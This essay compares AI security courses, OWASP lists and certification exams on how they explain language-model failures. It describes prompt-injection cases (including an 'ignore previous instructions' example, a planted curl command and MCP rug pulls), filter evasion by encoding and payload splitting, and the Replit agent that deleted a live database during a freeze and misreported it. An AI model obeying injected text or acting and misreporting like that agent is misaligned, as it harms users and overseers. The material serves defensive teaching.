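This need not be a contradiction. Human writing contains many pleas, compliments and claims of rank, along with the replies to them. A system that learns to continue such text will learn that help often follows an urgent request from someone who seems entitled to ask. Post-training for helpfulness could strengthen this tendency. This explanation does not require the model to feel sorry for anyone, and it makes a list of ways to persuade people a reasonable first guess at what will change a model's output. Dennett would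 call this approach the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so helps predict its behaviour.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, found across 126,000 conversations that classic principles of human persuasion made three reasoning models more likely to comply. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the effects were much weaker than those the researchers had found in older models, which suggests that developers can reduce this vulnerability even though the models still learn from human text.

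Minnich's claim that models lack "true" concepts of authority is stronger than her explanation requires. Research on role confusion found that models do represent who is speaking, and that this affects what they obey. The representation is easy to fool, but a poor sense of authority is still something a developer could try to improve.

The stronger objection to the social-engineering vocabulary is that students may picture a gullible employee without asking how good the comparison is. An employee who has turned down the same caller five times will probably become suspicious and may warn a colleague, but a chatbot without a memory of earlier conversations has no record of the earlier attempts. A trick that works on one copy of a model may also work on every copy, whereas employees differ from each other. Episode 5 also teaches ways to disguise words so that a filter misses them but the model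 can still interpret them, which has no close equivalent in conning a receptionist.

The picture also gives little indication of which appeals will succeed. In Minnich's demonstration, some fail and others work, and she doesn't explain why.

The videos don't show whether students actually picture an employee. The vocabulary has spread to at least one other teacher, whose commercial Udemy course, built on Microsoft's series, promises to explain "the psychology and technical tricks" behind successful prompts. That phrase is advertising, though, and students may understand "psychology" loosely.

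### The drive-through worker

Security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make the human comparison more carefully. Their January 2026 essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, begins with a drive-through customer who orders a burger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. Schneier and Raghavan ask why a language model might comply when the worker won't.

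They answer that people have several layers of defence. Instinct and culture give people a sense of what is normal, dealing with others teaches them whom to trust, and employers give them procedures and a manager to ask. People also have what the essay calls an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop when something feels off. These defences sometimes fail. In the 1990s and 2000s a man telephoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer, and talked managers into strip-searching their employees.

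Schneier and Raghavan argue that models flatten all these layers of context into similarity between texts. A chatbot asked whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money will answer no. But it doesn't "know", they write, whether it is really working at a restaurant or only answering a hypothetical question. They ask readers to "forgive the anthropomorphizing", and a few lines later they call models "far more gullible than people" and say that flattery and false urgency regularly fool them.

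Schneier and Raghavan mix the same two vocabularies as Microsoft, but they use the comparison to a worker mainly to list what a model lacks, and they base their advice on that list. For example, they say a drive-through agent should be trained narrowly to take food orders and should pass everything else to a manager. They also attribute the model's weaknesses to different causes. They trace overconfidence and eagerness to please to choices made in training, and treat the missing interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency, but say that resistance to prompt injection needs advances in basic science. They are inconsistent about prompt injection, first calling it "an unsolvable problem" and then saying that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. Their argument supports the second claim.

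Schneier sometimes compares models with technology instead of people. In 2024, as Slashdot quotes him, he compared them with the telephone network of the 1970s, where "data and control used the same channel" and callers could imitate the network's own commands. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), published a month after the drive-through essay, treats prompt injection as the first step in a longer attack, much as security staff analyse malware. The telephone comparison suggests separating commands from data, while the malware comparison is more useful to someone who expects prompt injection to succeed sometimes and wants to stop a later step.

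OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, rather than just comparing the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the company's comparison with scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit human inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. Treating them as the same could make it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

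This is a fair point about the cause, but in March 2026 OpenAI used the comparison for a different purpose, to argue for controls around AI agents. It described a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so ordinary software caps the refund for each customer and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the same job would have, and building those around the agent. This is much the same advice as PortSwigger's, but based on a comparison with an employee. Rules written for staff would still leave gaps, because they are designed for workers who remember who tried to trick them the day before. A company that copied them would also need to limit how many times one person can try.

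### Why one passed test proves little

Microsoft's separate written lesson, *What is AI red teaming?*, applies the prediction view more practically. Like PortSwigger, Microsoft warns that an attack can fail once and succeed on the next try because the model's output is probabilistic. It therefore repeats its tests and has automated much of the work.

Repeating the same prompt shows roughly how often an attack fails, but only for that wording. The dealership's visitors came closer to a proper test because they tried many different requests.

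Microsoft also advises testing again whenever a developer changes the model or the system prompt, because nobody can reliably predict what the change will do. A new sentence in a system prompt becomes part of the input to every later answer, including answers on subjects the developer wasn't thinking about. Someone with only the software view might retest just the feature that changed and miss the effects on other answers. The lesson recommends combining several defences, such as system prompt instructions and classifiers that flag harmful content.

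In episode 8 of the video series, Lopez introduces PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for automating such tests, and gives the models' variability as one reason to use it. The demonstration in episode 9 sends a model five requests for illegal information. A second model then scores each reply, counting anything but a refusal as a successful attack. The presenter says the scoring sometimes needs adjusting, depending on what one counts as harm. Automated scoring makes large-scale testing possible, but the score measures only whether the model refused a request it should have refused.

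### Alignment gaps

At the start of the series, the presenters name three risks built into generative models: fabrications, alignment gaps and prompt injection. Fabrications are confident falsehoods, such as invented citations. Alignment gaps arise when a model learns behaviour its developers didn't expect. According to the course page on Microsoft Learn, students will understand "model misalignment" by the end.

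Episode 2 touches on the subject when it discusses bias and harmful content in the training data. The later episodes focus on prompt injection and related attacks, and no episode is devoted to fabrications or alignment gaps. The word "alignment" appears again at the end of episode 5, where breaking a model's alignment means getting past its refusals. The student is the attacker in all twelve of Microsoft's labs. Four involve extracting a secret, three involve planting instructions in a web page, and in the other five the student leads a model step by step towards something it would refuse if asked directly.

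Some of this follows from the subject, since much of a red teamer's job is to play the attacker. The longer Black Hat course also covers traditional software flaws and what Microsoft calls responsible AI. But the presenters say in episode 1 that red teamers should play harmless users too. In the written lesson's example, Microsoft's team tested the new Bing and also checked what it produced for ordinary users. None of the labs has students practice playing a harmless user.

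Suppose a student who has finished all twelve labs learns that an email assistant has sent ten invoices to the wrong company. The labs have taught them to search the inbox for a planted message, which is a sensible first step. But there may be no such message if the user had only asked the assistant to deal with the overdue accounts.

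## SANS courses, OWASP lists and certification exams

PortSwigger and Microsoft offer their lessons free. Other training costs money, and some of it leads to a certificate that job applicants can show employers. SANS, an American company that trains security professionals, sells two courses on protecting language models. In late 2026 the self-paced version of the introductory course, *SEC411*, cost $2,999 and took about 24 hours. It had five practical labs and required no background in AI.

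SANS publishes a one-line description of each exercise, but not the exercise itself or what the instructor says about it. The descriptions show how SANS words its material, but students may hear a better explanation, since an instructor could briefly correct a badly worded line.

### Temperature, context and blind spots

The first lab, "LLM Basics", has a briefing followed by four short levels. In the level on temperature, students "control output randomness from deterministic to creative". Both labels are misleading. Answers from a busy server can vary even at temperature zero, as the 80 different replies about Richard Feynman showed. A high temperature will produce some inventive-looking answers and some that are just wrong.

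Students may not notice the first mistake while doing the labs, which they run in containers on their own computers. If the model also runs there and handles one request at a time, it will probably give identical answers at temperature zero. A student who later uses the same setting on a commercial service could reasonably expect identical answers and not get them.

The next level concerns the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. This matters for security because the developer's instructions share that space with everything else. When a conversation outgrows the window, the application has to drop or shorten something, and a badly designed application might drop those instructions. The SANS course later covers attacks that manipulate the context window.

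After a level on system prompts, students look for "blind spots". They probe the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), the false claims it makes confidently, its refusals, and how much its answers change when they reword a prompt. Most of these can cause trouble for a user who means no harm. None of Microsoft's twelve labs asks students to play such a user. The blind spots all concern what a chatbot writes, and the published description doesn't mention what a model might do with tools.

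SANS then devotes a whole lab to tokens. A simple filter looks for forbidden strings of characters, but the model receives tokens, so an attacker can exploit the difference by disguising a word, as in Microsoft's fifth episode, or by writing it in another language. Students practise these attacks and build defences that take tokens into account. The lab gives them more practice with the prediction view than PortSwigger's lessons do, though it deals more with how a model reads text than with why it continues the text in a particular way.

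### Is a system prompt a security boundary?

SANS tells students they will "shape model behavior through system prompts as a security boundary". Calling system prompts a boundary is doubtful, because security staff normally use the word for a limit that a system enforces, and a system prompt can shape behaviour very well without enforcing anything. A bank's server, for example, enforces a boundary when it blocks access to another customer's account no matter what someone types.

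The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community that publishes free security guidance. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers that the system prompt should not be treated as a secret, "nor should it be used as a security control".

OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who reads the prompt learns the limit and may try to get round it. But if only the prompt enforces the limit, a persuasive customer might get round it without seeing the prompt. If the bank's payment software enforces it, the bank could safely make the limit public. So OWASP says the real fault is that the application leaves the decision to the model. It says checks on who may do what need to be deterministic and auditable, and language models "are not (currently) conducive to this".

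OWASP's claim that prompt injection can "alter the system prompt" is loosely worded. An injection normally leaves that prompt unchanged and adds text that the model may follow instead. An investigator who compared the stored prompt with the original would find no change and might wrongly rule out an attack. OWASP also advises developers to avoid controlling a model's behaviour through system prompts where possible, which seems too strong. A system prompt is an easy way to set a chatbot's tone or keep it on topic, and an occasional lapse in tone does little harm.

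Read charitably, the SANS line may mean that students treat the system prompt as a boundary in order to test it, and watch it fail. The next level, which covers fragile prompts, fits that reading. SANS could also mean "boundary" loosely, as the place where a developer states what is allowed. But a reader with a security background has good reason to take the word literally. SecureFlag, another training company, uses the same phrase when it warns developers not to rely on a prompt's secrecy "as a security boundary". It also counts relying on the model to enforce critical controls as a security lapse.

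In the third lab, SANS has students "override weak system prompts to extract protected information". Students who complete it see a system prompt fail, which partly corrects the earlier line. But the word "weak" could lead them to conclude that the prompt needed better wording, when the safer conclusion is that the protected information shouldn't have been in it. SANS also promises to teach "production-ready defenses" for system prompts, which students could take as a promise of a strong prompt.

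In the rest of the lab, students get past a keyword filter by encoding their requests, and past a scanner that searches the model's answers for sensitive data. They then defeat a second language model that checks the user's intent. One technique is payload splitting, which means dividing a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless on their own. The final tasks each isolate one layer of defence. A student who has beaten them all has good evidence that no one filter is enough, which makes complacency harder. But every defence in the published description works by steering or inspecting text. The description doesn't mention repeating an attack on an application that keeps the secret out of the prompt, which would be the most direct way to correct complacency.

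The fourth lab in the SANS course covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. Students raise their access from "guest" to "captain", then configure defences. SANS describes these defences as filtering, monitoring and source citation. It doesn't mention access control among them, though it lists it as a topic for that part of the course.

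The last lab covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. An MCP server sends the model a description of each tool, and an attacker can hide instructions in that description. A malicious server can also show a harmless description at first and replace it later, an attack known as a rug pull. Students configure defences including description pinning, in which software stores the approved description and detects any change to it, however persuasive the new text is.

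The sequence partly corrects the first lesson, because students see prompts fail and, by the end, have practised at least one defence that doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. SANS doesn't state in its published material that a system prompt isn't a security boundary, but students may still learn this from OWASP's list, which SANS includes in the course.

SANS revises its course *SEC411* often. The January 2026 brochure describes two days of teaching and three labs, and doesn't mention MCP. By November the course had three days, five labs and a case study covering Anthropic's published safety disclosures about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and a US government suspension of access. The case study is where students are most likely to see evidence of how a model behaves without an attacker. SANS doesn't say which disclosures it uses, and describes the purpose as finding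 practical defences for organisations.

### SEC545: agents before transformers

The more advanced course, SANS's *SEC545*, lasts five days. The first day introduces language models, RAG, prompt injection and fine-tuning (training an existing model further). On the second day, students learn how developers build AI agents and connect them to tools. On the third day, they attack MCP servers, and only then study transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, along with the "mathematical foundations of predictive modeling".

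This order makes sense on the software view, because an engineer can restrict a component's inputs and permissions without knowing how it works inside. It probably does little harm on the other views. Learning the mathematics first wouldn't help a student predict whether an agent will look for a way around a blocked tool. Records of what agents have done when a tool was blocked would help more, but the published topics don't mention any.

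SANS advertises 20 labs and lists 19, one of them twice. Judging by the titles, three concern what a model writes or how to change it: prompt injection, fine-tuning, and safe use and moderation. Twelve concern the databases, tool connections, code libraries, pipelines and hosting services around the model. The other four are a model-training exercise, a threat-modelling exercise, an incident investigation in which students use AI, and a final competition to find and fix faults in AI infrastructure.

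The lab on "model serialization attacks" treats a model purely as software. Developers share trained models as files. One common format, Python's pickle, can carry instructions that run when somebody opens the file, so an attacker can use a downloaded model to take over a computer before the model generates any text. The attack doesn't depend on how the model handles language. SANS teaches students to scan such files and to sign models, so that a company can check where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. These checks would not detect that an unaltered, properly signed model invents invoice numbers.

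Much of this is new. The November 2024 brochure for SANS's *SEC545* describes a one-day course covering basic concepts, adding outside knowledge to a model, application architecture and hosting. The labs already included agents, which assessed job applicants' CVs in a chat application and worked with parts of Amazon's cloud service. By 2026 SANS had added MCP, authentication between agents, transformers, a day on the systems that train and deploy models, threat modelling, incident investigation and the final competition. Apart from the material on transformers and moderation, nearly all the additions concern the systems around the model.

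In 2024 students needed some experience writing Python and Bash scripts. In 2026 SANS also expects familiarity with "AI coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude Code". Most students will therefore start the course with a mental model of these systems, based on what the assistants have done for them.

SEC545 prepares students for the GIAC AI Platform Security (GAIPS) exam. According to GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs*, the two-hour, open-book exam tests the course's objectives through multiple-choice questions and practical tasks that use real tools on virtual machines. This format suits infrastructure, since an examiner can check whether a candidate has fixed a vulnerability in a server. A fault that appears in one run out of a thousand would be much harder to examine in two hours.

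GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS, says the exam covers "aligning foundational models for custom business requirements". Here "aligning" seems to mean fitting a model to what a company wants. In Microsoft's videos, breaking a model's alignment meant getting past its refusals. Someone could study alignment in both places without considering whether a model might do something that neither the company nor the user wanted.

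### Two OWASP lists and three kinds of cause

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of security risks, first published in 2023. Both SANS courses use OWASP's material and at least one certification exam names the list, so its wording is widely used. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added system prompt leakage. OWASP (2026) announced another edition in September, with research drawn from thousands of incidents and the same ten categories in a different order. It renames system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure", which covers anything an attacker can read back from the model's input that users weren't supposed to see.

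Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's ranking although OWASP found few recorded cases, so a top ranking doesn't necessarily mean that a failure is the most frequent. Practitioners worry about prompt injection more than the incident record alone would justify, but they could still be right, since victims may not recognise or report an injection.

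Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines agency as the ability to call functions or use other systems, which a developer grants, rather than as a will of the model's own. The vulnerability is whatever allows an unexpected or manipulated output to cause damage, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Such an output may result from an attacker's message, a badly written prompt or a poor model, but OWASP traces the vulnerability to developers allowing too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

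OWASP's example closely resembles the assistant that leaked the invoices. A developer wants an assistant to summarise incoming email, but chooses an add-on that can also send email. A malicious email then gets the assistant to search the inbox and forward sensitive information to the attacker. The developer could use an add-on that only reads mail, give the assistant read-only access to the account, or make the user press "send" on every message. Any of these would probably help just as much if the model had misread a request with no attacker involved. Limiting how many messages the assistant can send would reduce the damage, though OWASP notes that it wouldn't prevent the failure.

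This is the most useful of the definitions because a developer can act on it without deciding what a language model is. Only the word "malfunction" fits badly. An assistant that can't email an invoice and puts it in a calendar invitation instead may be doing what post-training rewarded, which is finishing the task, so someone looking for a malfunction might not find one.

OWASP published its separate list for agents in December 2025. The list introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This extends the older rule of least privilege from limiting what a program can access to also limiting how much it can decide without approval.

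In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) described the new systems as "autonomous, goal-driven agents". This is the language of the agent view, as is the name of the first entry, "agent goal hijack". They write that "hidden prompts turned copilots into silent exfiltration engines", and give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker causes the hijack through a familiar mechanism, indirect prompt injection, in which a hidden prompt redirects the assistant. According to Real Python, risks such as goal hijacking have no equivalent in a single exchange, but PortSwigger's example of the forwarding rule comes close, with one summary request, one malicious email and one unwanted action. The word "goal" also suggests that the effect may last, since a hijacked agent might keep choosing new steps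 towards the attacker's aim after the first has failed.

The last entry, "rogue agents", is harder to interpret. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduce it by saying that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which places the cause in the model's own behaviour. They cite an incident at the software company Replit, whose coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes and then gave a false account of what it had done. Nobody reported an attacker. The incident alone doesn't show whether the false account was concealment, as the entry suggests, or a confident invention of the kind SANS has students look for in their first lab.

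Security companies that summarise the entry tend to start with an agent that has been compromised. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* refers to "compromised or malicious agents" that act as insider threats. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* says that prompt injection, goal hijacking or tampering with a supplier can trigger the change in an agent's behaviour, and that the entry concerns what the agent does afterwards. Snyk also distinguishes the agent's loss of "behavioral integrity" from "the initial intrusion that triggered it". All three probably follow OWASP's full text, because their wording is so similar. Snyk says only that an agent "may" go wrong after an attack, which allows for an agent going wrong without one. But a student who learns about the entry from these summaries will probably think of an intruder first.

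The difference affects how a team investigates. Suppose the email assistant has sent invoices to a stranger. A team that suspects goal hijacking will search the inbox for planted text, as Microsoft's labs train students to do. A team that suspects excessive agency will ask why the assistant could send mail outside the company. A team that suspects a rogue agent will read through the assistant's earlier actions. This is worth doing because, as Snyk explains, each action may look reasonable by itself and only the pattern may be harmful. A rule that checks one action at a time would miss that pattern.

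OWASP's advice depends less on the cause of a failure than its vocabulary suggests. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the leaders of the 2026 edition as telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build a system in which a fooled model can't break anything important. The advice is sound, but "fooled" again implies that someone deceived the model.

### What two exams ask candidates to know

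CompTIA, a large certifier of IT workers, launched its SecAI+ exam in February 2026. Candidates have 60 minutes to answer up to 60 questions, some of them practical. CompTIA (2025) divides the exam into 15 objectives. ISACA, an association for auditors and security managers, offers a 90-question exam called Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM). Its outline lists 22 tasks that a certified manager should be able to do.

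One way to compare them is to classify each objective or task using only the sentence that states it. An objective counts as behaviour if the sentence is about a model's output or how it responds, and as controls if the sentence is about safeguarding an AI system or its data, including testing, monitoring, and preparing for and handling incidents. One that fits both counts as behaviour. Company organisation, law, general risk assessment and the use of AI as a tool count as neither.

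| Exam | Behaviour | Controls | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAI+ (15 objectives) | 0 | 7 (1.2, 1.3, 2.2–2.6) | 8 |
| AAISM (22 tasks) | 1 (task 20) | 12 (tasks 7, 9, 10, 12–19, 22) | 9 |

A few of these classifications are judgement calls. ISACA's task of keeping an inventory of data and assets, for instance, could move from "controls" to "neither", but no plausible reclassification would close the gap. SecAI+'s count rises slightly, to three of 15 objectives, if an objective qualifies when any of its sub-points names an error that a model can make without an attacker, such as an invented fact or a biased answer. The count covers published headings, not the number of exam questions on each subject, and CompTIA warns that its lists of examples aren't complete.

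An emphasis on controls is reasonable in an exam for security staff, especially since access controls work however one understands the model. CompTIA's treatment of the model behaviour it does cover is more worrying. Under one objective, candidates must analyse "the evidence of an attack", and the list of attacks includes hallucinations, excessive agency and overreliance. But hallucinations can occur without an attacker, excessive agency in OWASP's sense is a design fault, and overreliance is a mistake that people make. Several names on CompTIA's list match OWASP's 2023 edition, including model theft, which OWASP has since dropped. OWASP presented these as risks, and CompTIA may have turned them into attacks simply by listing them under that heading. A candidate who learns the list as written may assume that an attacker is responsible whenever a model invents a fact.

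The same objective lists prompt templates, encryption and least privilege among its "compensating controls", meaning safeguards that make up for a weakness elsewhere. A prompt template is fixed wording that the application puts around a user's request, so an attacker's wording can defeat it, as it can a system prompt, while least privilege holds whatever the attacker writes. CompTIA's published text doesn't rank the controls or give candidates a reason to prefer one to the other.

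CompTIA also expects candidates to monitor a model's "response confidence level", but doesn't say how to measure it. If the number comes from token probabilities, it reflects how likely the model was to produce that wording, which can be high even when the statement is false. A candidate who understands the model only as software might read a confidence level of 98% as a measured error rate of 2%.

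The only behaviour task in ISACA's outline is for managers to conduct "risk-based human oversight of AI inputs/outputs". "Risk-based" means that people won't check everything, so somebody has to choose what to check based on how they expect the model to behave. A manager who expects attacks will look at what an assistant did after reading outside documents. One who expects the model to make things up confidently will check figures and citations. One who expects it to keep pursuing a task despite obstacles will look at what it did after software refused its request. The outline doesn't specify which of these a candidate should expect.

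ISACA gives a much more definite picture in a 2026 blog post, *Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, which considers agents that can "adapt, route around constraints" and do whatever is technically possible. It concludes that nobody can validate such a system once and declare it safe. "You do not secure an agent by making it behave," it says, and it recommends checking every tool call against a policy while the agent runs. The AAISM outline requires managers to review their controls regularly but never mentions agents. A manager who had studied only the outline might review the rule against outside email every quarter and never think to check the calendar.

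## Courses for developers who build with language models

The security courses mostly teach people to attack or protect an application that already exists. Developers make the earlier choices, such as whether an email assistant can send mail, and what they have learned about language models affects those choices. University courses that require students to use AI for software engineering are still "relatively rare", according to *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026), so many developers probably learn from the free lessons that AI companies publish. One university course has students measure what a model gets wrong, which the companies' beginner lessons do much less.

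### Tasks with known answers

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University offered in spring and autumn 2024. Students compare several models on the same prompts, build applications, attack vulnerable ones, and then give models security tasks that have known answers.

The course begins with the prediction view, briefly describing models as probabilistic systems whose output can vary, but the building exercises soon turn to software. In one, students connect a model to a database through a ready-made set of tools. The resulting agent will look up a user's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), but it will also delete the whole table of users if someone asks. Students then replace the tools with a single function that can only look up a hash, and only for a username made of letters and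 digits. The new agent can't delete anything, whatever the model writes. But it will still give anyone another user's password hash, because the function doesn't check who is asking.

In a later exercise, students plant a command in a document about Bulbasaur, a Pokémon character. The agent's prompt instructs the model to write a line beginning "Action:" when it uses a tool, and the document lists Bulbasaur's abilities in the same format. The third "ability" is curl, a command that fetches a web page. When a user asks about Bulbasaur, the agent retrieves the document, runs the command, and reports that "Bulbasaur's abilities are Growl, Tackle, and Curl." The prediction view explains this well, since the model has just read text in the format it is supposed to write. Feng and Baker-Robinson attribute the damage to the software, which didn't clean the retrieved text or restrict what the command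 tool accepted.

The last part of the course covers when to rely on a model for security work. Feng and Baker-Robinson point out that if people have to double-check everything a model does, using it can cost an organisation more than it saves. They therefore chose tasks whose results students can check. Students ask a model to find, exploit and fix known flaws in web pages, to decode disguised programs when the students already have the plain versions, and to write firewall commands that the students have already studied.

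This teaches people to calibrate their trust in a system to how often it is right. Someone who has learned only the definition of a language model will expect some plausible mistakes, but won't know whether a particular model gets one firewall rule in five wrong or one in five hundred.

One exercise shows how much a model's success can depend on the form of its input. Students give a model a small program that accepts a single password. The models of 2024 had difficulty finding the password when given the program in assembly, a low-level language in which the password's first letter, M, appears only as the number 77. When students used a tool called Ghidra to turn the program into C, which is easier to read, the models found the password more reliably. Someone with the prediction view might have guessed that C would be easier, because training data contains more of it, but would still have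 to test both to find out how much it matters. Models have improved so much since 2024 that these results are probably out of date, but students could repeat the test.

The quality of the check matters too. In one exercise, students ask a model to add tests to code it generated, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the code and the tests. A better exercise starts with a program that extracts hidden data from a PortSwigger practice site by trying every possibility in turn. The model rewrites it to use binary search, which halves the remaining possibilities with each guess, and students run the new program against the site, which gives an independent check that it works. A program that still tried every possibility would also pass, so students would need to count the guesses.

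A handful of exercises can show that a model is bad at a task, but not that it is very reliable. If a model fails a fraction *f* of similar tasks, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so a model that fails a quarter of the time will pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. It takes about 300 straight successes to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Well-known puzzles can also make a model look better than it is, because its training data may include the solutions. A student who checks only the final answer could miss a harmful step, such as when an agent lists the right files but changes who can read them.

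Feng and Baker-Robinson don't report whether the course improved students' calibration. Their paper includes no grades, surveys or before-and-after tests, though it refers readers to a video about the results of offering the course. *From Texts to Shields* (2025) lists lessons from a pilot course on the same subject. One is to be sceptical of plausible outputs and beware of survivorship bias, which here could mean remembering the prompts that worked and forgetting the others. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't measure what students learned. To test calibration directly, instructors could ask students to predict a model's score on new tasks before and after the course, then compare the predictions with the results.

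### Definitions and verbs

Google's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, part of a free crash course in machine learning, explains language models purely in terms of prediction. A language model "estimates the probability of a token or sequence of tokens" within a longer sequence. In Google's example sentence, about what someone does in the kitchen when they hear rain on the roof, "cook soup" has a probability of 9.4%, "warm up a kettle" 5.2% and "cower" 3.6%.

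Google writes that an application uses these probabilities to make a prediction. The application might take the most likely entry, or choose at random among those above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3%, only these three entries exceed it, and the application keeps their relative odds. The chance of "cower" then rises from 3.6% to about 20%. This shows developers that some of a model's apparent behaviour comes from the application's settings. But the definition doesn't cover tools or post-training, so it wouldn't prompt a developer to ask what happens when the likely continuation is a command to send an email.

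Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, starts its agents course with an example. In *What is an Agent?*, an agent named Alfred hears a request for coffee, plans four steps and uses the coffee machine. The course then formally defines an agent as a system that relies on an AI model to act on its surroundings and reach "a user-defined objective". It describes the model as the agent's "Brain", where the thinking happens, and the tools as part of its "Body".

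The same lesson then ranks programs by how much control they give to the model's output. At the lowest level, the output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, it determines which of two branches of the code runs, then which function runs, and finally whether the program continues. This software view is more useful to a developer than the comparison to a brain, because the developer can choose how much control to give the output.

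Microsoft's *Introduction to AI Agents and Agent Use Cases*, the first lesson of another free course, defines agents as systems that let language models "perform actions by extending their capabilities" with tools and knowledge. It describes several types, including goal-based agents, which plan how to reach a goal.

OpenAI's *Building agents*, which now recommends the company's GPT-6 Astra model, is the only one of these lessons that includes limits in its definition of an agent. In that definition, an agent has instructions, tools and "guardrails (what it should not do)", and it acts "on the user's behalf". Later, OpenAI lists the parts of its toolkit, defining an agent as "model + instructions + tools" and guardrails as a separate part that filters unwanted inputs. A developer who worked from the second definition could leave out guardrails and still think the agent was complete.

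| Course | Verbs for the model or agent | Whose goal |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Baker-Robinson | generates, plans, executes | whoever gives it the task |
| Google | estimates, determines, predicts | none |
| Hugging Face | understands, reasons, plans, decides | the user's, or in one example the company's |
| Microsoft | interprets, plans, performs | "specific goals", without saying whose |
| OpenAI | thinks, decides, assesses, gets confused | the user's |

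None of these teachers write that a model wants anything, but "decides" is much more common. In its course *Claude Platform 101*, Anthropic also promises to explain "how an agent decides what to do".

In OpenAI's explanation of custom tools, "decides" means only that the model writes a request, which the developer's program can refuse. OpenAI runs built-in tools, such as web search, on its own servers and adds the results to the conversation automatically. It advises developers to start with a built-in tool if one does what they need. This saves work, but beginners who follow the advice may not learn that they can refuse what a model has "decided" to do.

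OpenAI warns that an agent with many similar tools could get confused and use the one meant for a different task, and suggests dividing the work between agents. The word "confused" is helpful because it gives developers a rough idea of when to expect a mistake, which can happen without an attacker.

### Whose goal an agent pursues

A "user-defined objective" suits Alfred, who serves one person. It fits less well with Hugging Face's later example of a customer-service chatbot, whose objectives might include "increasing sales conversion rates". If a customer asks this chatbot how to cancel an order, the customer and the company want different things, and the definition doesn't specify which of them is the user. The developer has to decide, preferably before deploying the chatbot.

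Hugging Face also describes such chatbots as learning from their conversations and adapting over time. That happens only if the application saves notes for later conversations or the developer retrains the model. Someone who took the description literally might expect a chatbot that was tricked on Monday to resist the same trick on Tuesday.

In all these lessons, the goal comes from outside the model. Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI don't discuss an agent that keeps trying to finish a task in a way that neither the user nor the company would accept. A beginner course can cover this problem, as Salesforce's *Know the Risks When Using AI Agents* does in a one-line warning about an agent that "pursues a goal in disallowed ways" while appearing to comply.

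### What learners practise, and when safety comes

In Google's exercise, learners decide whether a model based on six-word sequences will outperform one based on five-word sequences. The answer depends on the training data, because longer sequences give more context but most of them are rare unless the data is very large and varied. Learners should learn to expect poor predictions where a model has seen too few examples. That is a useful lesson about statistics, but it concerns an older kind of model that relied on counts of word sequences, and it has little to do with what an email assistant might send. Google's material on large language models, *LLMs*, ends with advice headed "Use LLMs responsibly" that mentions only bias.

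According to Hugging Face's *Welcome to the AI Agents Course*, students finish the course by building an agent for a benchmark and comparing its performance with other students' agents on a leaderboard. This also uses measurement to calibrate students' expectations, and it prepares them for agents that fail to complete their tasks. But if a leaderboard counts only completed tasks, an agent that stops to ask permission will score lower than one that guesses correctly.

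The main Hugging Face syllabus has no unit on safety or security. An optional bonus unit covers observability and evaluation, which would help a developer notice failures. Students can earn the first certificate after Unit 1 alone. That unit includes an example of a function for sending email that accepts any recipient and any message, and Hugging Face doesn't suggest asking the user before sending.

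Microsoft's *AI Agents for Beginners* covers safety in its sixth lesson, but the course tells learners to "start wherever you like", so they can easily miss it. The lesson, *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, defines a safe agent as one that "performs as designed". By that definition, an assistant that forwards invoices to anyone who asks would be safe if its developer had designed it to do so. All five threats in the lesson involve attackers, even "cascading errors", which could easily start with an ordinary mistake. Some of the advice, such as giving agents only the access they need and running them in a restricted environment, would help against mistakes as well as attacks.

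Microsoft's example of human approval is weak because the user's decision only changes which message appears on the screen. A model writes a four-line poem about the ocean, the program displays it, and the user types APPROVE or REJECT. If the user rejects the poem, the program prints a message that it is revising, then ends without revising anything. Approval matters most before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending an email or paying for a flight.

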